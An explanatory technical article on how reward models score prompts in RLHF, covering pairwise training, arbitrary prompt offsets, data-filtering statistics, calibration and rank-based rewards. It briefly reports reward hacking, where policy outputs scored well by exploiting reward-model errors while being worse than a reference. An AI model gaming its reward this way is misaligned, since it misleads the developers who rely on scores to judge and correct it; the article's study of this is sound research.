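# What low reward model scores say about a prompt

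## How a prompt comes to have a low reward score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt (a request to a language model) and one response to it, and returns a number, called the score. A higher score is meant to indicate a response that people would judge to be better. Developers use reward models in place of human judges because training a language model requires far more judgements than people could supply.

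A reward model scores individual responses. When a developer samples several responses to one prompt and nearly all of them score badly, training teams treat the low scores as if they described the prompt, and keep, drop or down-weight the whole prompt. Researchers disagree about what the low scores indicate.

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the policy at this stage, so that the reward model gives its responses higher scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks where a program can check the answer. Reward models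 are mostly used for tasks where no program can do this, such as writing advice, summaries or essays.

### Training on pairs

The usual training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator preferred. The preferred one is the chosen response and the other the rejected response. To build the reward model, developers take an existing language model and attach a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into one number. They connect that number to human choices with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

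P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two responses to it, and r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x. P is the probability that a person picks A over B. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. P is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when A scores one point higher than B, and about 0.95 when A scores three points higher.

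Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made probable under this formula. For each pair, the penalty is −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). If the chosen response scores two points above the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.13; if it scores two points below, the penalty is about 2.13. The penalty depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 1 and −1 give the same penalty as scores of 101 and 99. Lambert notes more generally that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preference unchanged. Both responses in a pair also answer the same prompt, so no training example compares answers to different prompts, and training does not determine the general level of a prompt's scores.

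Collecting more judgements per prompt doesn't change this. Annotators for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, all within that prompt. Other developers train on ratings, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4. A rating scores a single response, so it gives the model a level to fit. Of the six open reward models that *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) mainly tests, three learned from pairs and three from ratings. There are also generative reward models, which are language models that write out a verdict, often by comparing two responses.

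### What developers do with the scores

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of reward models by stage: selecting data, training the policy, and ranking responses at inference time. For interpreting a low score, it matters more whether a use compares several responses to the same prompt or pools responses to many prompts.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the top one. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) turned this into a training method by fine-tuning the policy on the top-scoring responses and repeating the process. They ranked responses only within each prompt, partly because the standard reward model learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Such a method works the same whether a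 prompt's scores run from 1 to 3 or from −9 to −7.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also works on pairs, but it trains the policy on them directly. In the common recipe the policy writes several responses, and the highest-scoring becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Training then minimises

−log sigmoid(β log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)])

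where π is the probability that the policy writes the response, π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the scale. Minimising this makes the chosen response likelier relative to the rejected one. The reward model's scores appear nowhere in the expression. They have done their work once the pair is picked.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the classic reinforcement learning method for this job, uses the scores themselves. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes the response more or less probable depending on whether the score exceeds an expected value, which another model estimates for that prompt. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the policy does not learn to produce odd text that happens to score well. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer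 related method, drops the extra model. It takes a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation (*ThinkPrior*, 2026). Adding a constant to every score in the group therefore has no effect on the result, and if all the scores are equal, the prompt's rewards provide no training signal.

The level of the scores matters when developers filter data. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Selecting the best response to each prompt keeps all five prompts in the training set, but selecting the five best responses overall keeps two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response scored 0.6 when the cutoff was 0.7. If the fifth prompt's scores had all been 0.2 higher, its best response would have been selected, even though the ranking of its responses would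 have been the same.

### Four statistics that go by the same name

To drop "low-scoring prompts", a developer first has to reduce several scores to one for each prompt. Published methods do this in at least four ways.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, average the scores of ten sampled responses. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P.*, use the score of the rejected response, which is the lowest among up to 64 samples. They combine it with the length of that response and the reward gap between the best and worst responses. Others have adopted the idea. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) uses the lowest of several ratings as the overall score of a machine-written prompt, and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) keeps a prompt only if its rejected response scores at least −1 and its reward gap is at most 1. *AIR* (2025) sorts preference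 pairs by the score of the chosen response, the higher of the two. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, score the policy's output against a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good.

These statistics can put the same prompts in opposite orders. Suppose prompt A asks for a paragraph in plainer English, and the policy's four attempts score 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. Prompt B is a logic puzzle, and the four attempts score −2.0, 0.5, 2.5 and 3.0. Suppose also that a professional editor's version of the paragraph scores 2.6, and that a terse but correct solution of the puzzle scores 0.8. (All of these numbers are invented.)

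| Statistic | Prompt A (rewriting) | Prompt B (puzzle) | Which prompt is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.3 | 1.0 | B |
| Lowest | 1.0 | −2.0 | B |
| Highest | 1.6 | 3.0 | A |
| Mean minus reference | −1.3 | +0.2 | A |

The policy rewrites paragraphs reliably but never very well, and it solves the puzzle about half the time. Neither prompt is *the* low-scoring one.

The highest and lowest scores also depend on how many responses the developer samples. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of 5 is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 64 about 2.3, so a threshold tuned for one sample size will be wrong for another. The reward model is also more likely to have overrated the top response than the others, and to have underrated the bottom one.

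The mean is steadier, but it is still an estimate from a sample. If a prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of ten has a standard error of about 0.32, and the mean of 32 about 0.18. Xiao and colleagues settle on ten because the distribution of means across prompts looks nearly the same with ten samples as with twenty. This is limited support, since two prompts can swap ranks without changing the overall distribution. They also cite a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a p-value below 0.05, but such a result is ordinarily evidence that two distributions differ. Ten samples are probably enough to tell the top quarter of prompts from the bottom quarter, but too few to place a prompt near a cut-off.

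### What the mean reward consists of

With unlimited sampling the mean would settle on what Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, define as the expected reward of a policy on a prompt. They caution that this quantity includes an arbitrary value that depends on the prompt, because pairwise training permits one. It helps to write the parts out:

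mean reward = prompt offset + true quality of the policy's answers + reward model error + sampling noise

The prompt offset is a constant added to the score of every possible response to the prompt, so it doesn't change how the responses rank. True quality is how good the policy's responses are on average, on a scale that is the same for every prompt. Reward model error is how much the reward model overrates or underrates those responses on average, after subtracting the offset. Sampling noise is the random variation that comes from which responses the policy happened to write.

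A developer observes only the sum. A mean reward of −1 may come from good answers (quality 2) to a prompt whose offset is −3, from equally good answers that the reward model underrates by 3 points, or from bad answers that it scores accurately. The parts other than quality do not seem to be small. On one set of prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated that differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variation in six reward models' scores, but about zero percent of the variation in human ratings.

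Each competing explanation of a low score concerns one of these terms. If the number is arbitrary, the offset is low and the answers may be fine. If the task is hard, true quality is low because the policy doesn't produce the better answers that exist. True quality is also low if the prompt is defective, for instance if it asks for a summary of an attachment that nobody attached, but in that case a stronger policy would gain little because no answer can be very good.

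When people disagree about what they want, a response has no single true quality. If half of all readers want a blunt answer and half want a gentle one, the quality of a response depends on who judges it, so no single score from the reward model would be correct.

The other two explanations involve errors by the reward model. A blind spot is a kind of prompt or response that the reward model systematically scores wrongly, such as correct answers in an unusual format. An unfamiliar input is one unlike the reward model's training data. The reward model is more likely to score it wrongly, but the error can raise the score as easily as lower it.

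The equation separates the offset from the error, but a developer can't always tell them apart from sampled scores. Suppose that the policy answers some prompt only in verse and that the reward model marks verse down by two points. Every sampled score falls by two, just as it would with an offset of −2. Only a response in prose, which this policy never writes, would reveal the difference. A developer can, however, choose a statistic in which the offset cancels. The mean, lowest and highest scores include the full offset, while the reward gap and the difference between the scores of a response and a reference answer do not. A low result in the comparison with a reference may still only mean that the reference was excellent or that the reward model overrates it.

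More than one of these explanations can apply to the same prompt. For example, a Welsh-language question about inheritance tax that leaves out the year of death is hard, defective and probably unlike the reward model's training data, and its offset could take any value.

### One number, opposite decisions

Because a low score is ambiguous, developers cite it as grounds for opposite choices. Xiao and colleagues discard prompts with a low mean score, which they read as a sign of difficulty. Yu and colleagues discard prompts with a low worst score, on the theory that unclear or contradictory requests produce poor and erratic answers. Shen and colleagues keep the lowest-scoring tenth of their new prompts and add it to their existing training prompts. About 90 percent of the new prompts had scored above 0.5, which would mean that the policy beat a strong reference answer nearly every time. When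 they inspected the outputs by hand, they found that many high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and had scored well through reward hacking, or exploiting the reward model's errors. They therefore take the low-scoring prompts to be the ones where the score can still be trusted.

The link between low scores and difficulty is disputed. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examined open preference datasets and found that scores tend to rise with the difficulty of the query, for both chosen and rejected responses. The finding does not contradict Xiao and colleagues outright, because it covers responses already in the datasets rather than new samples from one policy. But it does mean that a low score can't be treated as a general measure of difficulty.

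Some of the conflict between dropping and keeping low-scoring prompts is also less direct than it sounds, because the two sides compute different statistics. With the two invented prompts, a filter that drops the one with the lower mean, or the lower worst score, removes the puzzle and keeps the rewriting request. A filter that keeps the one with the lower score relative to its reference also keeps the rewriting request.

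## Whether scores can be compared between prompts

To drop low-scoring prompts, a developer has to compare the scores of answers to different prompts. A short algebraic proof shows that the usual way of training a reward model does not guarantee that this comparison is meaningful. Measurements on existing reward models show that their scores do contain some information about which prompts got better answers, but the scores also differ greatly between prompts in ways that human ratings do not support.

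### Pairwise training leaves the level open

Take any reward model r and make a second one, r′, by adding a prompt offset:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Here c can be any function of the prompt x that ignores the response y. It might add 5 to every prompt that contains a question mark. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

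The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on this difference, so r and r′ have the same loss on every training pair. They also give the same order of responses to each prompt, because that order depends only on the signs of these differences.

A filter can still treat the two very differently. Suppose a policy writes three wedding toasts for one prompt and three database queries for another, and two reward models score them as follows (the numbers are invented):

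| | Toast scores | Toast mean | Query scores | Query mean | Dropped at a threshold of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5 | Query prompt |
| Reward model 2 | −0.5, 0.0, 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 1.5 | Toast prompt |

Reward model 2 scores every toast 2 points lower than reward model 1 does, and every query 1 point higher. Both models imply that a person would pick the best toast over the worst one 73 percent of the time, and the best query over the worst one 88 percent of the time. They fit any set of human choices between toasts, or between queries, equally well, and which prompt the filter drops depends only on c(x).

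More detailed preference labels don't make scores comparable between prompts. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) studies labels in which annotators also rate how much better the preferred response is, from "negligibly" to "significantly", but it still models these labels through differences in reward. A label of "significantly better" trains the reward model to widen the gap between the two responses' scores, and that gap can be the same whether both scores are high or low.

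The proof concerns what the training loss determines. A trained reward model still ends up with particular levels, which depend on the language model it started from, the data and the details of the optimisation. It also uses the same weights for every prompt, so training can't adjust each prompt's offset independently. The levels might therefore be informative even though the loss doesn't require it.

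Training on ratings does require it, at least for the prompts in the training set. If the error on a response is its score minus its rating, the average squared error over the responses to one prompt splits into two parts:

average squared error = variance of the errors + (mean score − mean rating)²

Adding c(x) does not change the variance, but it turns the other part into (mean score + c(x) − mean rating)², which is smallest when the shifted mean score equals the mean rating. Suppose annotators rated two responses 3 and 1, and the reward model scores them 5 and 3. The gap between the scores is right, but the mean squared error is 4 because both scores are two points too high. A pairwise loss would not penalise the extra two points.

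This depends on how well the ratings themselves can be compared between prompts. If a rater gives a 4 to the best answer one could reasonably expect to each prompt, the ratings are relative to the prompt. Raters scored helpfulness from 0 to 4 in both HelpSteer and its successor HelpSteer2, but differences between prompts account for about 26 percent of the variation in human ratings in HelpSteer and about 0 percent in HelpSteer2. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who computed these shares, note that the datasets differ in their responses, raters and rating procedure, so the cause is unclear.

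The level of a reward model's scores on a new prompt is also a prediction, and it can be wrong. On HelpSteer2, reward models that had learned from ratings were still far from the human figure. In *Poolwise*, the prompt accounted for 34, 51 and 57 percent of the variation in scores for the three reward models that had learned from ratings, and 45, 53 and 64 percent for the three that had learned from pairs.

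### Mean reward is predictable from the prompt

Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested whether a prompt's mean reward can be predicted without sampling responses to it, which would be impossible if offsets were random from prompt to prompt. They took 4,000 prompts, 1,000 each from coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat, and had five open language models write 32 responses to every prompt. Three small reward models, all trained on pairs, scored the responses. The researchers then used an off-the-shelf embedding model, which gives texts of similar meaning similar numbers, to convert each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers. They fitted a linear formula from those numbers to the mean reward on half the prompts and tested it on the other half.

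They measured success by R², the share of the variation in mean reward that the formula accounts for. An R² of 1 means the formula predicts perfectly, 0 means it does no better than guessing the average, and a negative value means it does worse. Each cell gives the range over the five language models.

| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Mathematics | Instruction following | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
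| OpenAssistant-RM | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B-RM | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM-RM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

So the levels are far from random, although for two of the reward models the formula is nearly useless within mathematics and instruction following. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate about two reasons why the levels aren't random. Preference datasets usually contain many prompts with only a few responses each, which may push a reward model to use a single scale for all of them. Some kinds of response, such as refusals, may also get low rewards in the training data whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts something in common.

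A predictable level isn't necessarily meaningful, because an offset can be just as predictable as quality. If a reward model took 3 points off every programming prompt for no good reason, a linear formula would learn to predict lower rewards for those prompts, and R² would go up.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues have evidence that their predictions capture more than an arbitrary offset for each prompt. They used the predictions to choose which of the five language models should answer a given prompt, and did better than by always using the same model. But this choice compares models on the same prompt, so any offset cancels. The result supports the predicted differences between models but doesn't test the predicted level of reward. They also repeated the routing exercise on multiple-choice questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward has no arbitrary offset,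 and routing by predicted reward still worked. So the prompt can also be used to predict real differences in how well a model will do, and one would expect a high R² whether the predictions capture offsets or these real differences.

Human ratings are needed to separate the two. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a similar formula for six larger reward models on HelpSteer2, and it predicted 7 to 31 percent of the variation in mean reward. People's ratings hardly vary between these prompts, so at least some of what such a formula predicts is a difference that human raters do not see.

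### Selecting from a common pool

*Poolwise* mainly tests the level itself. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pool the responses to many prompts, keep the 30 percent with the highest scores, and average the human ratings of those responses. An offset can move all the responses to a prompt above or below the cut.

Their main pool has 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, and they keep 454 of the 1,512 responses. One annotator had rated each response. Picking at random would give an average rating of 2.83, and picking by the ratings themselves would give 3.73. Picking by reward model score gives 3.20 to 3.33, depending on which of the six models is used.

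Part of that gain comes from preferring the better responses to each prompt, which requires no comparison between prompts. To isolate the level, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two small language models write twelve more responses to each prompt, then centred the scores of the four original responses by subtracting the mean score of those twelve. Centring left the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest fall was for a recent reward model from the Skywork series, where centring replaced half of the selected responses. The responses it added had an average rating of 2.65 and those it removed had an average of 3.31, so the overall average fell by 0.5 × (3.31 − 2.65) = 0.33.

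Centring, which removes a prompt's level from its scores, made the selection worse whether 10 or 70 percent of the pool was kept. If the level had been pure noise, centring should have improved the selection. Two commercial language models that rated the responses directly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected worse responses after centring. All six reward models did too when a program checked whether responses obeyed explicit formatting instructions. On news summaries, judged by how much of the important content they contained, five of the six did worse and the sixth barely changed.

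This is the best evidence that levels mean something, but it doesn't show that offsets are small. Centring subtracts what the responses to a prompt have in common, including both the offset and the average quality of the answers. On these prompts, the loss of information about quality outweighed any gain from removing the offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried subtracting only a fraction of the mean, choosing the fraction that worked best on each half of the prompts. It was zero for every model on both halves, except in one case, where it was a tenth.

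The remaining errors are also mostly in the overall level of each prompt's scores. Keeping each reward model's ranking within every prompt, but choosing the best number of responses to take from each prompt, would raise the average rating by another 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts after that would add at most 0.06. These figures somewhat overstate the possible gains, because the ideal selection is made using the same ratings that are used to evaluate it, and each rating comes from a single annotator. Still, on this dataset the reward models are much better at ranking the answers to one prompt than at judging which prompts have good answers.

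#### Teaching the level

A training experiment in the same work compares reward models that differ only in what they learn about the level. As described above, the squared error splits into the variance of the errors and the squared difference between mean score and mean rating. The researchers trained one reward model on both parts. They trained a control on both parts as well, but shuffled the mean ratings among the prompts, so that it learned levels that belonged to other prompts. They trained a second control on the variance alone, so that it learned no level. All three used the same 5,239 prompts with four rated responses each, and the researchers repeated the training five times at each of two model sizes.

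On 1,123 new prompts, the larger version with correct means selected responses rated on average 0.118 points higher than those selected by the version without a level, and 0.111 points higher than those selected by the version with shuffled levels. The smaller model gave similar results. But the version without a level ordered responses within a prompt slightly better, getting 76.1 percent of pairs right against 75.3 percent for the version with correct means. The usual benchmark is accuracy on same-prompt pairs, so a developer who used it to choose between these two versions would pick the one that selects worse data from a pool.

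Using the correct means also helped in a comparison on preference pairs from HelpSteer2, where the selection was 0.180 points better than that of a reward model with ordinary Bradley–Terry training. This is a little surprising because the average rating varies little between HelpSteer2 prompts. One possible reason is that a pair's average rating still indicates whether those two responses were good, even if another pair for the same prompt would have had a different average.

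#### How much of the level people agree with

In HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's mean score and its mean human rating ranges from 0.40 to 0.58 across the six reward models. The two therefore share 16 to 34 percent of their variance (the square of the correlation). Even for the best model, about two thirds of the variation in mean score has no linear relation to the mean human rating.

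That comparison uses the same four responses on both sides, so it partly reflects how well the reward model recognises that these particular responses are good. A stricter version compares the mean score from half of a prompt's responses with the mean human rating from the other half, which tests only what carries over from one set of responses to another. The correlation drops to between 0.22 and 0.31, or 5 to 10 percent of the variance. But the human ratings are noisy too, and their means from the two halves correlate at only 0.38. Compared with that, the reward models do fairly well, and most of the shortfall arises because each half has only two ratings.

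The result depends on the data. For Reddit posts, with votes used instead of ratings, the strict correlation was between 0.00 and 0.09, although votes on one half of the replies correlated at 0.54 with votes on the other half. Votes also reflect how many people saw a post, which a reward model has no information about.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also rescored the HelpSteer responses after replacing every prompt with the same generic instruction. The correlation with mean human ratings fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, but the scores still clustered strongly by the original prompt. Answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and a style, and these evidently affect the scores even when the original prompt is missing from the reward model's input. Much of the apparent prompt offset therefore comes from the text of the responses.

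It is not known whether better selection leads to a better policy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a small model with DPO, one on data filtered by raw scores and one on data filtered by centred scores. Each version won only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the starting model. The language models that judged the comparisons often changed their verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped, so the test was unlikely to detect a difference. *Poolwise* also selects responses, whereas a filter on mean reward removes whole prompts. Prompts with poor answers may be the ones the policy should be trained on.

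### What calibration covers

A reward model is usually called "well calibrated" if its score differences correctly predict how often people prefer one response to another. For example, among all pairs of responses where the score difference implies an 80 percent chance that people prefer response A, people do prefer A in 80 percent. Developers sometimes use a fixed threshold because a model is well calibrated, but this kind of calibration does not by itself justify one.

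The standard summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into groups by confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions, and averages the absolute differences, weighted by the size of the group:

ECE = Σ (pairs in group / all pairs) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose the reward model has an average confidence of 0.9 on 100 pairs and is right on 80 of them, and has an average confidence of 0.6 on another 100 pairs and is right on 65. The error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075.

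This calculation uses only score differences within a prompt, so both reward models in the example of the toasts and the queries would have the same expected calibration error, which could be zero. We can use calibration on pairs to judge how far to trust a score gap of 2 points, but not to work out what a score of 2 means.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests both properties of its reward model, which was trained on users' reactions to chatbot answers. For pairs, the paper converts the score difference into a confidence with the formula sigmoid(a × difference + b), fitting a and b on half of a benchmark. On the other half, larger differences went with higher accuracy. For the level, the reward model predicts whether a user reacted well or badly to a single answer, with conversations of all kinds mixed together. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that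 a randomly chosen answer with a good reaction outscores a randomly chosen answer with a bad one. Those two answers usually belong to different prompts, so arbitrary offsets between prompts would lower the area. The area was significantly higher for this model than for conventional reward models.

For the level to be calibrated, responses with a score of 2 should have about the same human rating whatever the prompt. Suppose their average rating is 3.0 overall, but 2.8 on short prompts and 3.2 on long ones. A developer who only plots ratings against scores for the whole dataset will miss this difference, and a score threshold will still treat long prompts unfairly.

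Existing reward models do seem to have this fault. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split 356 single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts at the median length and found lower mean scores on the longer half for all seventeen reward models and open language-model judges they examined. The difference was between 0.02 and 0.39 standard deviations and was statistically clear for fifteen of them. Human ratings differed by 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which is within the margin of error. For ten of the seventeen, the drop was clearly larger than any drop in the human ratings. A filter on mean reward would therefore tend to remove longer prompts, which may well be the more detailed ones, more often than the quality of their answers justifies.

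The same score cutoff can also keep a very different fraction of responses on another dataset. A cutoff that kept 30 percent of responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26 to 35 percent on the other half. On HelpSteer2, it kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the six main reward models. The HelpSteer2 responses come from different language models and may be better, so this isn't necessarily a failure of calibration. Either way, a developer who copies a published cutoff such as −1 can't know what fraction of a new dataset it will keep.

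### Methods that remove the level

One way to handle arbitrary offsets is to express each score relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. The simplest version subtracts the score of a reference answer, as Shen and colleagues do in effect. This cancels the offset but makes the result depend on the quality of the reference answer.

A single reference also adds noise. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the score of one other rated response to the same prompt, the average rating of the selected HelpSteer responses fell by 0.19 to 0.30 points, compared with 0.14 to 0.21 when they subtracted the mean score of three. The loss also depended on which model wrote the references. For every reward model, it was greater with six references from a small Qwen model than with the full set of twelve. With six from a small Llama model, it was sometimes greater than with the full set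 and sometimes smaller.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, go further and replace the score with a rank. Before training, they sample 100 responses to each prompt from the starting model. A new response's score is then the fraction of those 100 that it outscores, with ties counting half. If it beats 70 and ties with none, its new score is 0.70. They call this the calibrated reward, which is another sense of "calibrated" because the calculation uses no human judgement.

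Converting scores to ranks keeps the order of responses, apart from possible ties, and removes any offset or other distortion that preserves that order. If the starting model's responses all have different scores, their ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so the starting model averages 0.5 on each prompt and no prompt is low-scoring by this measure. A prompt on which every answer is terrible looks the same as one on which every answer is excellent. Ranks also don't preserve the size of the gaps between scores. The best and worst sampled responses are about 1 apart whether their original scores differed by 10 points or by 0.01. By a bound that Balashankar and colleagues give, a rank estimated from 100 samples is within about 0.14 of the true rank with 95 percent probability.

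Once training is under way, the average rank becomes informative again. It equals the policy's win rate against its starting point on that prompt, according to the reward model's scores, so an average of 0.5 late in training means the policy has made no progress on that prompt. At a given distance from the starting model, policies trained on ranks won more often than policies from competing methods on two dialogue datasets and did about equally well on summaries. The judge was a larger reward model that agreed with human preferences about 77 percent of the time.

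Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train the reward model to estimate its own offset. They worry that the model may learn to favor a format regardless of the prompt. If most training responses to one kind of prompt are academic papers, and those prompts happen to have a high offset, the model may also give a high score to an academic paper when the user asked for a short brief. They add a small layer that uses only the prompt to predict the mean score of its responses. During training, they add a penalty on the squared difference between each response's score and this prediction. They then subtract the prediction from the score and train the policy on the result.

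In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. The ordinary reward model scores a technology article (−3.01) above an actual advertisement (−3.15). The new method scores the advertisement higher, at −4.19 against −5.76. The subtraction takes the same amount off both responses, so it can't have reversed the order. The extra penalty must have reversed it by changing what the reward model learned. The penalty pulls the scores of the chosen and rejected responses towards a common value, which may discourage large rewards for format.

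Wang and colleagues assume that different kinds of prompt should have similar mean rewards once the bias is removed. This assumption does little harm in PPO, which already compares each score with an expected value for the prompt. It would be a mistake in a filter wherever prompts really differ in the quality of their answers, and the centring results suggest that they do in HelpSteer.

### Methods that supply a level

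The alternative is to collect human judgements that provide information about the level. Annotators could compare responses to different prompts, for example by deciding whether a toast answers its prompt better than a query answers its own. The Bradley–Terry formula still applies, but the difference in scores now contains c(toast prompt) − c(query prompt), so offsets affect the loss. For the middle responses in the earlier example, reward model 1 gives the toast an 82 percent chance of winning and reward model 2 gives it 18 percent. A handful of such judgements would distinguish the two models, which is impossible with same-prompt pairs alone.

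The comparisons need to link all the prompts, directly or through other prompts. If they do, the scores across the whole dataset are fixed except for one constant. That constant shifts every score equally, so it can't change which prompts rank lowest.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue for cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Two responses by the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators can easily pick the wrong one. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, so the labels should contain fewer mistakes. In their mathematical model of an annotator, quadrupling the variance in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5 to 77.8 percent. They also trained reward models on 40,000 same-prompt or 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons and used each model to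 pick the best of 500 responses. The models trained on cross-prompt comparisons picked better responses, and their advantage was largest when the responses to each prompt were very similar.

That experiment used existing reward models instead of human annotators. When two responses answered different prompts, the one with the higher score was preferred. This is only valid if the model's score levels are already correct across prompts, which is in doubt. The experiment also tested the new reward models only on choosing among responses to the same prompt. It is not yet known whether human annotators can give consistent answers when comparing, for example, a toast with a database query, or whether reward models trained on those answers have better levels.

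User reactions avoid the awkward comparison because each one concerns a single response. Peng and colleagues studied the messages users wrote after each answer in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 such messages, about 82 percent contained no explicit feedback, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. A language model sorted the messages into five levels of satisfaction. The researchers then identified some implicit approval, corrected the labels for complaints about justified refusals and discarded the neutral cases. This left 186,000 responses with labels from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

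Their reward model learns the probabilities that a response's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, which equals the expected label. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Adding a constant to the scores for one prompt would make the probabilities wrong and increase the loss, so training constrains the level of the scores on each prompt. A score near 1 therefore means that the user will probably reject the answer, whatever the prompt.

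However, the meaning of a score depends on how users behave. People who paste in an error message and ask for a fix will report back if the fix fails, but someone who gets a dull poem may just leave. If so, programming prompts will score lower than poetry prompts even when the answers are equally good. The labels also come only from users who reacted, who may not be typical.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested the larger of Peng and colleagues' two reward models. The responses it selected from the HelpSteer pool had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of 3.20 to 3.33 for the six main reward models, three of which were trained only on pairs. Centring lowered that average by 0.165 points, also within the range for the six models. So the level of its scores is informative, but on this dataset a training method that fixes the level gave no visible advantage over methods that don't.

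## The task is hard for the model

If a model answers a question ten times and every answer gets a low score, a natural explanation is that the question is too hard for it. If so, the scores are roughly right, and better answers exist but the model rarely or never writes them.

Xiao and colleagues turn this into a definition. The difficulty of a prompt x is the mean reward of N sampled responses y₁ to y_N:

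D(x) = [r(x, y₁) + … + r(x, y_N)] / N

The paper uses N = 10. A high D means an easy prompt, despite the name. Its rationale is that a prompt is hard for a model if the model's answers to it are consistently poor, and that the average score measures how poor they are.

Other researchers define difficulty in nearly the same way. *LATTS* (2025) defines the difficulty of a reasoning step as one minus the expected score of the steps the model might write there. *SPROUT* (2026), a paper on image generators, discusses the negative of the expected reward as a measure of difficulty. It adds that this measure doesn't directly change the size of an update in methods such as GRPO, although developers use it to choose prompts. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) uses low scores to find the mathematics questions that a student model can't yet solve. Checking the answers against a key would be more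 direct, but a reward model also works where no key exists.

### Whether the low-scoring prompts are the hard ones

Xiao and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 61,000 prompts. Two open models, Tulu and Mistral, wrote the responses, and a Skywork reward model scored them.

To check mean reward as a measure of difficulty, researchers sorted the prompts by mean reward, split the list into quarters and drew 200 prompts from each. They asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of these 800 prompts from 1 to 10 and grouped its ratings into four equal bins. The bin matched the quarter for more than 85 percent of prompts, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

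This is surprisingly high, because GPT-4o seems to have matched Skywork's ranking more closely than another reward model did. Xiao and colleagues compared Skywork with ArmoRM, which has a different loss and different training data, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between their mean rewards. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.) The two reward models' lowest quarters shared about 9,400 prompts, or roughly 60 percent of a quarter. Agreement about the middle quarters is normally lower.

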